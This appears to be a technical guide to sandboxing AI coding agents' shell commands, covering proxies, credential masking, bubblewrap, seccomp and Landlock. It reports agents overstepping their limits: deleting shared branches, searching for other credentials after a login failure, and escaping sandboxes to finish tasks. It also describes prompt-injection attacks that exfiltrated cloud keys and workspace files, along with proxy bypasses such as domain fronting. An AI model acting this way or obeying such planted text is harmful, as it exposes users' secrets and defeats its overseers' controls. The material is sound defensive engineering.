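# Sandboxing AI-generated code and commands on Linux and Windows

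## Why AI-generated commands need a sandbox, and what a sandbox can enforce

A sandbox is an environment that runs a program under limits enforced by something other than the program itself. These limits can cover which files the program may open, which other computers it may contact, and how much memory it may use. Sandboxing has long protected users from software they don't trust, and AI agents have made it part of everyday programming. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it run commands and use tools. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and whole programs, then run them on a real computer, often the user's laptop, and often before anyone has read the code.

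Unless something restricts them, AI-generated commands can do anything the user account they run under can do. Linux and Windows offer several ways to restrict them, from permission checks on a single running program to a full virtual machine. These methods differ considerably in what they block and how much overhead they add.

### From the model's text to a running process

A language model only produces text, so a separate program, called the harness, has to run the commands it writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, including `shell`, which takes a command, a working folder and a time limit. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README (the text file that introduces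 the project), and the model requests `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

The command is only text, and can do no harm, until the harness runs it. With OpenAI's tool for developers who build their own agents, documented in *Local shell*, the model sends the command and the developer's own code executes it. OpenAI advises developers to sandbox that execution, or at least to check the command against strict lists of what to allow and what to refuse.

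When the harness runs a command, the operating system creates a process, a running program with its own private memory. Every process belongs to a user account. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, a new process on Linux inherits copies of its parent's user and group numbers, which the system checks when the process tries to open a file. Windows keeps the equivalent information in an access token, an object that records an identity and its privileges, and Microsoft says every process that runs on a user's behalf has a copy. So `cat README.md` runs as the person who started the agent, and so would a command that erased their photographs or read the keys to their employer's servers. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex starts with the permissions of a real user, and the sandbox has to take some of them away.

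The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks these identities and controls files, memory, processes and devices. The processor helps keep it separate from everything else. Applications run in what Microsoft calls user mode, where they cannot touch the operating system's memory; the kernel runs in kernel mode, without that restriction. To use anything outside its own memory, a process has to send the kernel a request, called a system call. Even `cat` needs several, to open the file, read it and write the text out. Without system calls, a program could still do arithmetic, but it could not save the result or send it to anyone.

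Nearly everything harmful that a command could do therefore passes through one interface, which makes sandboxing practical. A sandbox can add checks at that interface or put a different kernel behind it, as a virtual machine does. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. It runs on a real computer (the host) under a hypervisor, the program that shares out the real hardware.

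Limits at this level also apply to processes that the text of a command doesn't show. A command to run a project's tests may start dozens of other processes that don't appear in the command line, and a filter that only reads the command can't restrict them. Wiesen notes that the restrictions on a Codex command pass down to every process it starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that Claude Code's sandbox has the same property.

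### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups the risks by source. One source is the user, who may intend harm, want to bypass an annoying check, or ask for a destructive command without understanding it.

The model itself is another source of harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's own incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent hit a login error halfway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Anthropic separates honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what its actions will affect, from overeager behaviour, where it understands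 the goal but goes further than the user would allow. Anthropic also lists models that pursue goals of their own, though it had not seen this in practice when it wrote. In its experience, better models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

Outside attackers are another risk, because an agent reads web pages, files and tool output, and text in any of these can influence what it does next. Planting instructions in such text is known as prompt injection. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a README with unusual instructions that the agent follows. An attacker can also reach the agent through the user. In an Anthropic security exercise, an employee launched Claude Code with a prompt that an attacker had written, and Claude sent out the user's cloud credentials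 in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the instructions came from the user.

A sandbox does not have to distinguish between these cases. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, regardless of who or what issued the command.

### Mistaken code and code that looks for weaknesses

How strong the boundary has to be depends on what the code does when it is blocked. Mistaken code does the wrong thing through ordinary operations, such as deleting the wrong folder, and if the kernel refuses, it prints an error and stops. Adversarial code tries another route, and it may look for flaws in the boundary itself.

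OpenAI's first attempt at a Windows sandbox illustrates the gap. Wiesen's team wanted to cut commands off from the network without asking the user for administrator rights, which ruled out the Windows firewall. So they changed environment variables, settings that programs read by convention, to send network traffic to a dead address, and made dummy scripts run in place of the usual remote-login tools. This stopped a lot of normal traffic from developers' tools, but any program could ignore the settings and open a connection directly. Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". OpenAI replaced it with firewall rules tied to a separate account, both because malicious code could bypass it and because many harmless programs contain their own networking code and would have bypassed it too.

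A kernel check that refuses access to a file stops a mistaken command about as well as a virtual machine that does not contain the file, but code that attacks the kernel may get past the check by exploiting a kernel bug. The developers of gVisor, a sandbox that keeps programs away from the host's kernel, describe a program under ordinary kernel restrictions as "only one system call away from host compromise". They are explaining their own product, and the phrase makes escape sound easier than it usually is, but their point seems right, because the program can still make calls to the kernel that confines it.

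An honest user's agent doesn't fit well in the "mistaken" category, because prompt injection can turn its next command into an attacker's command, and ordinary programming tasks involve downloading and running strangers' code. Code can also behave adversarially when no attacker is involved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview-based study of how software practitioners handle permissions, observes that agents by design try alternative paths after a refusal, and Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox just to complete a task. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) cites research on models' growing ability to escape sandboxes as a reason for the company's plan to use small virtual machines for riskier work, but it gives no figures, so the size of this risk is hard to judge from that source.

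### Why asking a person is weak protection

The simplest control is a permission prompt, where the harness shows the proposed command and waits for the user to approve it. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before every write, shell command or network connection. Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved roughly 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

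These percentages alone don't show how well people review commands, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% if 93% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic tested how people respond to dangerous commands in a study of 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command (approving it had no real effect). Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts.

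The human result should be treated with caution, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and because Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the result would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for prompts to count as a strong defence.

Fatigue is part of the explanation. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of permission design, 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and 3 of 16 read them carefully. Prompts also often give users little to read. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in deployed products show one raw command line, which gives less information than any other common format. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of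 `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In the same study, user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 reports analysed, mostly because users had switched on automatic approval. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people do reject proposals when they can see what they are judging.

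Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Commands inside it can write to the workspace (the folder the agent is meant to work in) but have no network access by default, and most run without a permission prompt. In Anthropic's internal usage, this cut permission prompts by 84%. The drop shows that most of what a coding agent tries to do fits within fairly tight limits, so a sandbox need not make the agent useless. The figure doesn't measure safety, since a harness that approved every command automatically would eliminate prompts altogether. The case for safety rests on the kernel, which refuses writes outside the workspace whether or not anyone is paying attention. People may also look harder at the few prompts that remain, which would fit the decline over long sessions, but the 84% figure is not evidence of that.

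The automated classifier doesn't remove the need for a boundary either, because it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. According to Anthropic's documentation, permission settings decide whether an action runs, and isolation restricts what a command can access once it runs.

Isolation cannot ensure that an agent does only what the user asked. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace and still did more than anyone had asked. File permissions cannot distinguish a wanted rewrite of a file from an unwanted one. If the sandbox allows any connection to the outside, data that the agent can read may leave through it. The limits also apply only to what runs inside the sandbox. Bolin points out that Codex, for instance, sandboxes its own shell tool, but tools that the user connects from other suppliers have to enforce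 their own restrictions.

### Where the boundary can lie

The available mechanisms put the boundary in one of four places:

1. With permission checks on a process, the command runs directly on the host, and the host's kernel refuses it certain files, connections or system calls.
2. A container gives a group of processes its own file system and its own limits, but their system calls still go to the host's kernel.
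3. A user-space kernel, such as gVisor's Sentry, is an ordinary program that answers the system calls itself, so that few requests reach the host's kernel.
4. A virtual machine gives the command a separate, complete kernel, with a hypervisor between that kernel and the host.

The order follows how directly the command can reach the host's kernel, which is a decent guide to strength against adversarial code but not a strict ranking. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if set up correctly. It warns that a virtual machine is not automatically safer, because its security depends on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates hardware devices. Containers get no fixed rating, since their strength depends on the setup. The four can also be combined. For example, gVisor puts its Sentry under Linux's process restrictions, so an attacker who breaks the Sentry must still defeat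 the host's kernel.

None of them determines which files the command should be able to access. A virtual machine with write access to the user's whole home folder leaves that folder as exposed as before.

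## Deciding what a command may read, write and connect to

Whatever mechanism enforces the boundary, someone first has to write a policy specifying which files, network destinations and secrets the code may use. The running example is a developer who keeps a Python program called `invoices` in a Git repository, a folder whose history is tracked by the version-control program Git. She asks an agent to change the program so that it prints its reports as aligned tables. The agent edits a few source files, installs one package, `tabulate`, from PyPI (the public index of Python packages), and runs the tests with `pytest`.

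The job needs one project folder, a working Python installation and a connection to PyPI. It does not need access to her photographs, her SSH keys (which log her in to other computers) or her employer's servers.

### Each command, or the whole agent

The harness can run outside the sandbox and start each shell command inside one. Alternatively, the user can run the whole agent, including the harness, in a single sandbox.

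Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies to individual commands and doesn't cover much of what else Claude Code does. According to Anthropic, the harness's own tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. A sandbox setting that stops commands from reading a folder doesn't stop the Read tool, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the WebFetch tool. Hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points, run with the user's full access. So do local MCP servers, which are programs that offer the model extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

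By default, the sandbox in GitHub Copilot's command-line version covers MCP servers and language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor) as well as commands, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* explains that the built-in file tools run outside the sandbox and use separate permission checks. GitHub says Copilot's hooks run on the developer's machine in the same shell as Copilot itself, so a sandbox around the model's commands doesn't restrict them either. The agent in Zed, a code editor, sandboxes only terminal commands and web fetches.

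Suppose a planted instruction tells the agent to find SSH keys. If the sandbox hides them, `cat` fails, but the agent can still try the built-in file reader, where only a permission rule or an approval prompt can stop it. Anthropic therefore considers the command sandbox insufficient for unattended runs. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox runtime, which applies the same isolation to any program.

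That has drawbacks too. The harness must reach the model, so the sandbox has to allow connections to the provider's domain and contain a credential for the model. The harness also writes to its own settings folder. Anthropic warns that a session with access to those settings can plant a hook or a tool server that runs without a sandbox at the next launch.

Isolation can also make an agent less reliable. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran entirely in a virtual machine, and when that machine failed to start, the user had no working agent to ask for help. Anthropic moved the loop that calls the model to the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine. It says the change had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts the code.

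That seems fair as far as the code goes, but another advantage of the original design was that no program outside the boundary could grant exceptions. Claude Code's harness can grant them. When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may try to run it again without the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the user or a classifier reviews the attempt, or nobody does. Copilot offers a similar retry after the user approves it. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* notes that the retried command can receive the user's real secrets. Both products let the user turn these retries off, and there is little reason to leave them on for a job as predictable as `invoices`.

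With the developer at her desk, sandboxing each command is reasonable here, as long as she repeats the path rules in the file tools' permission settings.

### Reading: the whole disk or a short list

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer but restricts writing much more tightly. The broad read access prevents many puzzling failures. Even a simple Python program opens libraries, time-zone data and security certificates from folders all over the system, and if the policy leaves out one of those folders, the resulting error may have no obvious link to the sandbox.

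Under the same default, commands can read private files unless the user blocks them. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives the folders that hold SSH keys and Amazon cloud keys as examples. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block.

Letting a command read widely is risky even when its network access is blocked. The command's output goes to the model, and so to the model's provider, with or without a sandbox. The output also becomes part of the conversation, so a misled agent could pass it to a web tool that runs outside the sandbox.

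A short list of readable paths is safer, and it isn't hard to write for a well-understood job. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example Codex profile that allows the workspace and the minimal system paths that common developer tools need, but blocks `.env` files, where projects often keep passwords. Claude Code users can get close to this by blocking the whole home folder and then allowing the project folder again. Copilot also starts from a list, which includes the workspace and selected system and tool folders but not the rest of the home folder. That list is still worth checking, because it includes package managers' settings and any access tokens stored there.

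When rules cover both a folder and its subfolder, the rule for the subfolder usually takes precedence. *Codex CLI Split Permissions* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex on Linux applies its rules from the broadest path to the narrowest. In Vaughan's example, a command can write anywhere in a repository except the `secrets` folder, where it can only read the `public-keys` subfolder. Some controls are too coarse for such distinctions. The rules in Docker's *Organization filesystem access policies* determine which folders a sandbox may include, but not which files inside them an agent can read or change.

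### Writing: files that other programs will run

The agent has to write to the project folder, but some files there control what programs outside the sandbox do. Git keeps its records in a subfolder called `.git`. This subfolder can also hold hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically at events such as a commit. Git's configuration file, in the same subfolder, can name other programs to run. If a sandboxed command plants a hook there, the harm comes later, when the developer types `git commit` in her own terminal and the hook runs with all her rights.

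Agents' settings carry the same risk. A project's `.claude` folder can define hooks and permissions for Claude Code, and its `.mcp.json` file can list tool servers to start. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of vulnerabilities that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, a downloaded repository contained a settings file that defined a hook, and Claude Code ran the hook at startup. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading such files. But consent doesn't help if a sandboxed command later edits the settings of a project the user already trusts. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to these files, and to editor settings and shell startup files in the working folder.

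The products protect `.git` differently. Claude Code blocks changes to Git's hooks and configuration but leaves the rest of the folder writable so that the agent can commit. Codex makes the whole folder read-only, according to Vaughan. Copilot's default policy lets commands write to everything in the working folder, including `.git`, so Git works normally but commands can change its hooks. They can also change `.github/hooks`, from which Copilot can load its own hooks, so a careful user would add a read-only rule for that folder.

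For `invoices`, all of `.git` can be read-only. The agent can still look through the history and compare versions, and the developer makes the commit herself after reading the changes.

Protecting individual files is fiddly. Even a settings file that doesn't exist yet needs protection, since the harness may load it as soon as it appears. Claude Code on Linux puts an empty read-only file at the missing file's path while a command runs. Copilot creates a folder instead, so a user who blocks a missing `.env` file ends up with a folder called `.env`. On Linux, Anthropic's standalone runtime lists protected paths only at launch, so it misses any repository that a command creates afterwards. Anthropic advises users to review what an unattended session has created.

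A list of protected files can't include the source code and tests the agent is working on, because it must be able to change them. When the developer runs them outside the sandbox, whatever the agent wrote runs with her rights. Exceptions to the sandbox make this worse. If she lets `docker compose`, which starts containers, run outside it, the agent can edit the file that specifies which containers to start. She should also have the agent install packages into a separate Python environment, in a scratch folder that she deletes afterwards, because anything planted in her usual environment would run the next time she used it.

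### Symbolic links

A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that redirects to another path. Suppose the workspace `invoices` contains a link called `notes` that leads to the developer's SSH folder. A check that only compares text would accept any path beginning with `invoices/notes/` because it appears to be in the workspace, and the system would then open her private keys. The check has to follow links before comparing the real location with the policy. Anthropic mentions the order of these steps as a potential trap in its account of Cowork's file controls.

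The danger is greatest where an ordinary program does the checking, as a harness does for its own file tools. Even if the program follows links correctly, another process can change a link between the check and the use, so it is safer for the program to open the file first and then check which file it opened.

Links also make rules harder to write. On macOS, the temporary folder `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, and a rule for Anthropic's runtime has to name `/private/tmp`. When a Copilot user grants access to a path that is a link, Copilot also allows the link's current target, but it doesn't automatically allow the targets of other links inside an allowed folder. Excluding those targets seems right, since the agent may have created the links.

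### Credentials

Passwords, keys and access tokens are the most dangerous things for a command to read, because a thief can often use them from anywhere. In Anthropic's security exercise of February 2026, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The attack began when a researcher emailed an employee and asked them to run a ready-made prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions for Claude to read the file containing the user's Amazon cloud keys and send the contents to an outside server.

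The attack worked in 24 of 25 attempts, but all of them used the same well-disguised prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how often such attacks work in general. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Either a file rule that hid the keys or a network rule that blocked the outside server would have stopped the theft.

The simplest policy is to leave credentials out of the sandbox. `pip`, Python's package installer, can download from PyPI without an account, and the tests can use made-up passwords. The key for the model stays with the harness. Some jobs need a secret only at the start. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available during setup, while dependencies install, and removes them before the agent begins work.

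Some jobs need a login, for instance to upload commits to a shared repository. Claude Code and Copilot can then give the command a placeholder instead of the real token. A proxy, a go-between program outside the sandbox, replaces the placeholder with the real token when a request goes to an approved server. Copilot does this by default for Git and GitHub's command-line tool, and it restricts Git credentials to their original server and repository path.

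With this technique, known as masking, a stolen placeholder is worthless, but the agent can still misuse the login while it runs, for example by uploading bad code. VS Code warns that access to an allowed service can permit writes and deployments as well as reading. Masking also protects only what the user has configured. GitHub's version doesn't hide secrets in credential files. Claude Code's version can on Linux, but by default it leaves the real file readable if the user's search pattern doesn't find the secret. Anthropic advises blocking access to the file when the pattern might miss the secret.

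If a credential has to go inside the sandbox, it should permit as little as possible. Cowork's virtual machine, for example, receives a restricted token for a single session, and revoking it leaves the user's own login intact.

### The network: an egress proxy step by step

Claude Code's sandbox starts with no allowed domains. Copilot's sandbox allows outbound internet connections by default, so turning it on does not by itself stop data from leaving. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's rule for its own use of Codex, which is between the two. Codex can connect to expected destinations, some destinations are always blocked, and unfamiliar ones need approval.

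An egress proxy is the usual way to enforce such a list. All outbound traffic from the sandbox has to pass through it. In Claude Code, installing `tabulate` would go roughly like this:

1. The sandbox gives the command no direct route to the network. On Linux, it does so by starting the command in a separate network namespace.
2. The harness runs the proxy outside the sandbox and puts its address in environment variables, which `pip` reads.
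3. `pip` asks the proxy for a connection to `pypi.org`.
4. The proxy compares that name with the lists of allowed and denied domains. If neither list has it, the harness may ask the user, or the proxy refuses at once under a strict setting.
5. The proxy looks up the numerical address behind the name. It refuses if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the user's own machine or the metadata service from which cloud machines can obtain credentials.
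6. The proxy opens the connection and relays data in both directions. `pip` and PyPI encrypt that data between themselves with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic.

The owner of a domain chooses which address it leads to, so without the local-address check in step 5, the owner of an allowed domain could direct the proxy to private services on the host. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address the name gave. It still skips the check when it forwards traffic through a company's own proxy, because that proxy looks up the name.

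The first step prevents programs from bypassing the proxy, because a program that ignores the environment variables cannot connect. If a direct route remains, programs can ignore the variables and use it, as they could in OpenAI's first Windows sandbox. Copilot still has this weakness on Windows. GitHub says that programs that ignore the proxy settings there can connect directly and get around the user's domain rules, but that they cannot do so on Linux and macOS. On Windows, firewall rules can close the direct route.

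Blocking that route breaks some legitimate software. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` ignore the proxy variables, so under Claude Code they can't connect even to an allowed server. Users may be tempted to run them outside the sandbox, but then the file and network rules no longer apply.

A policy also has to cover connections that never leave the machine. Programs on the same computer often communicate through Unix sockets, which look like files. Docker, the container tool, receives instructions through one, and Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command use that socket effectively grants access to the whole host.

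### What the proxy cannot read

Because the traffic is encrypted, an ordinary proxy can identify the domain the command requested and measure how much data passes, but it can't identify the page or account, or read the content. It can't distinguish between a download from GitHub and an upload of the developer's files to a stranger's GitHub account.

The proxy can't reliably verify which site a program reaches. Many websites share the same front-end servers, so a program can name an allowed site to the proxy, then ask the shared server for a different site inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic lists this technique, domain fronting, among the limitations of Claude Code's sandbox. It works only where the shared servers permit it, so it is a narrower problem than uploads to an allowed site.

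A proxy can read encrypted requests if it presents its own certificate and programs in the sandbox trust that certificate. It decrypts each request, then opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. The policy can then depend on what the request does. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, for example, describes a setting that lets users of Codex's cloud version limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web's methods for retrieving information. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026) describes a similar mode for the version that runs on the user's machine. That mode turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose way of relaying traffic, because the proxy can't check whether an encrypted SOCKS5 connection only retrieves information.

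Allowing only retrieval requests makes large uploads harder, but a program can still leak stolen text by putting it in the web address it requests. Decrypting traffic also breaks some tools. For example, GitHub warns of failures in programs that accept only one particular server certificate or that use a credential to sign their requests. In Claude Code, decryption is experimental and only inserts masked credentials, so users who want to filter content have to supply their own proxy.

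### When data left through an approved domain

Allowing even one domain can let an attacker steal files, as an outside researcher's report to Anthropic showed. Cowork needs Anthropic's API to work, so its proxy allowed `api.anthropic.com`. In the attack, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its list of allowed domains, so the files were stolen even though the virtual machine and the proxy both worked as designed.

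Anthropic now treats each domain on its allowlist as permission to use every function that anyone can reach through it. It had previously regarded the list as a set of safe destinations, but allowing `api.anthropic.com` so that Claude could run had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Restricting requests to retrieval methods could not have solved this, because each query to the model also sends data.

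Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic placed this check inside the machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request.

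Anthropic could make this repair because it runs the service and issues the tokens. A user who allows `github.com` or a cloud storage service would need a decrypting proxy with rules about accounts, or would have to accept the risk. Anthropic also observes that its hypervisor, gVisor and system-call filters have been dependable, while the proxy it built itself failed. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that custom network rules deserve at least as much testing as the isolation around them.

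For `invoices`, the developer can grant access to just the two hosts `pip` needs, `pypi.org` for the index and `files.pythonhosted.org` for the packages. She should list both names exactly, because a wildcard covering all of PyPI's subdomains would also allow `upload.pypi.org`, where package authors upload their packages.

The tests don't need the network, so she can open these domains only for the installation. Claude Code's auto mode can do this by opening named domains for one command and closing them when it ends. She should also have `pip` accept only ready-built packages, because building a package from source can run its author's code during installation. The code in `tabulate` then runs for the first time in the tests, without a network connection. These steps don't establish that `tabulate` is the right package or that it isn't malicious, so she should still check the name before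 installing it.

### The finished policy

The policy also needs resource limits, because a faulty test can loop forever, fill the memory or start processes until the computer stops responding, without touching a forbidden file. The figures below are generous guesses for a small test suite. For a real project, it is better to measure a normal run and allow a few times as much. When time runs out, the harness has to stop every process the command started, because a test runner may leave child processes running.

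| Part of the policy | Setting for `invoices` |
|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | Every shell command and all the processes it starts. The harness stays outside, its file tools follow the same path rules, and retries outside the sandbox are off. |
| Readable paths | The workspace `~/work/invoices`, the scratch folder `~/scratch/invoices`, and the system folders that hold Python, shared libraries and certificates |
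| Writable paths | The workspace, except for the protected paths, and the scratch folder, which holds the Python environment, package cache and temporary files |
| Protected paths in the workspace (read-only) | `.git`, `.github`, `.claude`, `.codex`, `.mcp.json`, `.vscode`, `.idea`, `.devcontainer` |
| Hidden paths | `.env` files in the workspace and the rest of the home folder |
| Network during installation | `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, through the egress proxy |
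| Network at all other times | None, including services on the host |
| Credentials | None |
| Resource limits | 2 processor cores, 4 GB of memory, 256 processes, 5 GB of new files and 10 minutes per command |

On Windows, the same folders would be in the developer's user profile. If she wanted to leave the agent running overnight, she would have to put the whole agent inside the boundary. The policy would then also need to allow connections to the model provider's domain through a proxy that accepts only her session's token. It would also need to include a settings folder for the harness, with read-only access to the files that define hooks, permissions and tool servers.

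## Restricting a process on Linux without a container

On Linux, a small program called a launcher can enforce most of the `invoices` policy without a container image or administrator rights. It sets up kernel restrictions and starts the command under them. Claude Code and Codex both use a launcher named bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`. (On macOS, they use the built-in Seatbelt framework.) The launcher has to combine several kernel features because no single one can enforce the whole policy.

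### Namespaces

A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of something that the rest of the computer shares. The launcher starts with a user namespace, because creating the other kinds normally requires administrator rights. Inside a new user namespace, the launcher has an administrator's powers, but only over what belongs to that namespace. For example, it can rearrange its own view of the files, but it still can't read a file that the developer's account couldn't read. A user namespace alone doesn't restrict the command, and it adds some risk because it lets ordinary programs use parts of the kernel that are otherwise reserved for administrators.

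With these powers, the launcher creates a mount namespace, which has its own arrangement of folders. If the launcher leaves a folder out, the command can't open it under any name. The launcher also creates a process namespace, in which the command sees only itself and its descendants, so it can't stop the developer's editor or inspect its memory. This namespace doesn't limit how many processes the command can start.

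A new network namespace has no connection to the outside. It can't allow `pypi.org` while blocking everything else, so the launcher has to add a controlled outside connection.

### Read-only and writable mounts

A bind mount makes an existing file or folder appear in the new arrangement, either writable or read-only. Later mounts cover earlier ones, so a launcher can mount the workspace as writable and then mount its `.git` folder on top as read-only.

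Mounts only distinguish reading from writing, so they can't let a command append to a file without also letting it erase the contents. They also apply equally to every program in the sandbox, and their paths must be known when the command starts. To enforce a rule such as "hide every `.env` file", OpenAI's Codex searches for matching files beforehand, down to a depth the user can set, so the rule misses files that appear later.

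If a command run by Claude Code creates `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs` at the top of the workspace, Git can treat the workspace itself as a repository, with its own hooks and configuration. Anthropic says that on Linux the sandbox deletes these items if they appear while a command is running.

### No new privileges

Some programs run with more rights than the person who starts them. The file for `sudo`, for example, is marked setuid, so the kernel runs it as the file's owner, the administrator. The no-new-privileges flag makes the kernel ignore such marks for a process and all its descendants, and no process can remove the flag. bubblewrap sets the flag because setuid programs have traditionally been used to escape older forms of file isolation.

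The flag doesn't remove any rights the account already has, so a command running as the developer can still read her SSH keys without `sudo`. But the kernel requires the flag before an ordinary process can use either seccomp or Landlock.

### Seccomp filters

A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs at each system call. It reads the call's identifying number and arguments, then allows or refuses the call. A launcher can use a filter to block calls that a test suite never needs, which leaves hostile code with less of the kernel to attack.

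The filter can check a system call's arguments only as numbers. When a program opens a file, the argument is the memory address of the path, and the filter can't read the memory at that address. It therefore can't allow one file and refuse another, or distinguish between network addresses. It can refuse a whole type of socket, because the type is passed as a number.

A filter also has to cover every way a program can perform an operation. Linux's io_uring feature lets a program queue file and network operations in memory it shares with the kernel, without a separate system call for each one. *Commit graph* (2026), a copy of Codex's change history, shows that the developers added the three io_uring calls to the list of refused calls in February 2026.

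### Landlock

Landlock lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights or namespaces. The process chooses which kinds of access to restrict and lists the folders where each kind is still allowed. The kernel refuses those kinds of access everywhere else. The process can tighten these limits later but can't lift them.

Landlock's coverage has grown with successive Linux versions. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) explains that the first version of Landlock handled only files, and that the fourth added rules for ports used by TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. The sixth version, in Linux 6.12, can also stop a process from sending signals to processes outside the sandbox or connecting to some of their local sockets.

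A Landlock network rule can name a port but not a server, so allowing port 443 for PyPI allows it for every other site too. Landlock also can't restrict UDP traffic in the versions that Wang and Zheng describe. File rules can only grant access, so after one rule makes the workspace writable, no other rule can make `.git` read-only. To protect `.git`, the launcher would have to grant write access to the workspace's other contents one by one.

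### A command line for the sample job

The bubblewrap project describes its program as a toolkit for building sandboxes, with no security policy of its own. The protection depends on the command-line options, which Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)* documents. Bubblewrap starts with an empty file system in memory, adds whatever the options specify, and frees the memory when the last process exits.

The script below runs the `invoices` tests. It assumes a recent Ubuntu and a single `.env` file at the top of the project.

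```bash
P="$HOME/work/invoices"
S="$HOME/scratch/invoices"

keep=()
for f in .git .github .claude .codex .mcp.json \
         .vscode .idea .devcontainer; do
  keep+=(--ro-bind "$P/$f" "$P/$f")
done

timeout 10m bwrap \
  --unshare-all --unshare-user --disable-userns \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr --ro-bind /etc/ssl /etc/ssl \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
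  --proc /proc --dev /dev \
  --size 1073741824 --tmpfs /tmp \
  --bind "$P" "$P" --bind "$S" "$S" \
  "${keep[@]}" \
  --ro-bind /dev/null "$P/.env" \
  --clearenv --setenv HOME "$S" \
  --setenv PATH "$S/venv/bin:/usr/bin" \
  --chdir "$P" \
  --new-session --die-with-parent \
  --seccomp 9 \
  -- "$S/venv/bin/pytest" 9<"$HOME/.config/invoices.bpf"
```

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `timeout 10m` | Stops bubblewrap after ten minutes |
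| `--unshare-all` | Creates every kind of namespace that bubblewrap supports, including a network namespace with no outside connection |
| `--unshare-user --disable-userns` | Makes the user namespace compulsory, then prevents the command from creating more of them |
| `--ro-bind /usr` and `/etc/ssl` | Adds Python, shared libraries and certificates, all read-only |
| `--symlink` | Recreates the links from older system folder names to `/usr` |
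| `--proc`, `--dev` | Adds process information for the sandbox only, and a small set of device files |
| `--size`, `--tmpfs` | Adds a private temporary folder in memory, limited to 1 GiB |
| `--bind` | Makes the workspace and the scratch folder writable |
| `"${keep[@]}"` | Inserts the read-only mounts for the eight protected paths |
| `--ro-bind /dev/null` | Covers the `.env` file so that the command can't read its contents |
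| `--clearenv`, `--setenv` | Removes the developer's environment variables and sets the two that the tests need |
| `--chdir` | Starts the command in the workspace |
| `--new-session` | Disconnects the command from the developer's terminal, so it can't enter text there |
| `--die-with-parent` | Kills everything in the sandbox if bubblewrap or the program that started it dies |
| `--seccomp 9` | Loads a compiled filter from the file that the last line opens as number 9 |

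The script mounts only two folders from the home folder. The SSH keys and photographs don't exist inside the sandbox, so the home folder needs no rule.

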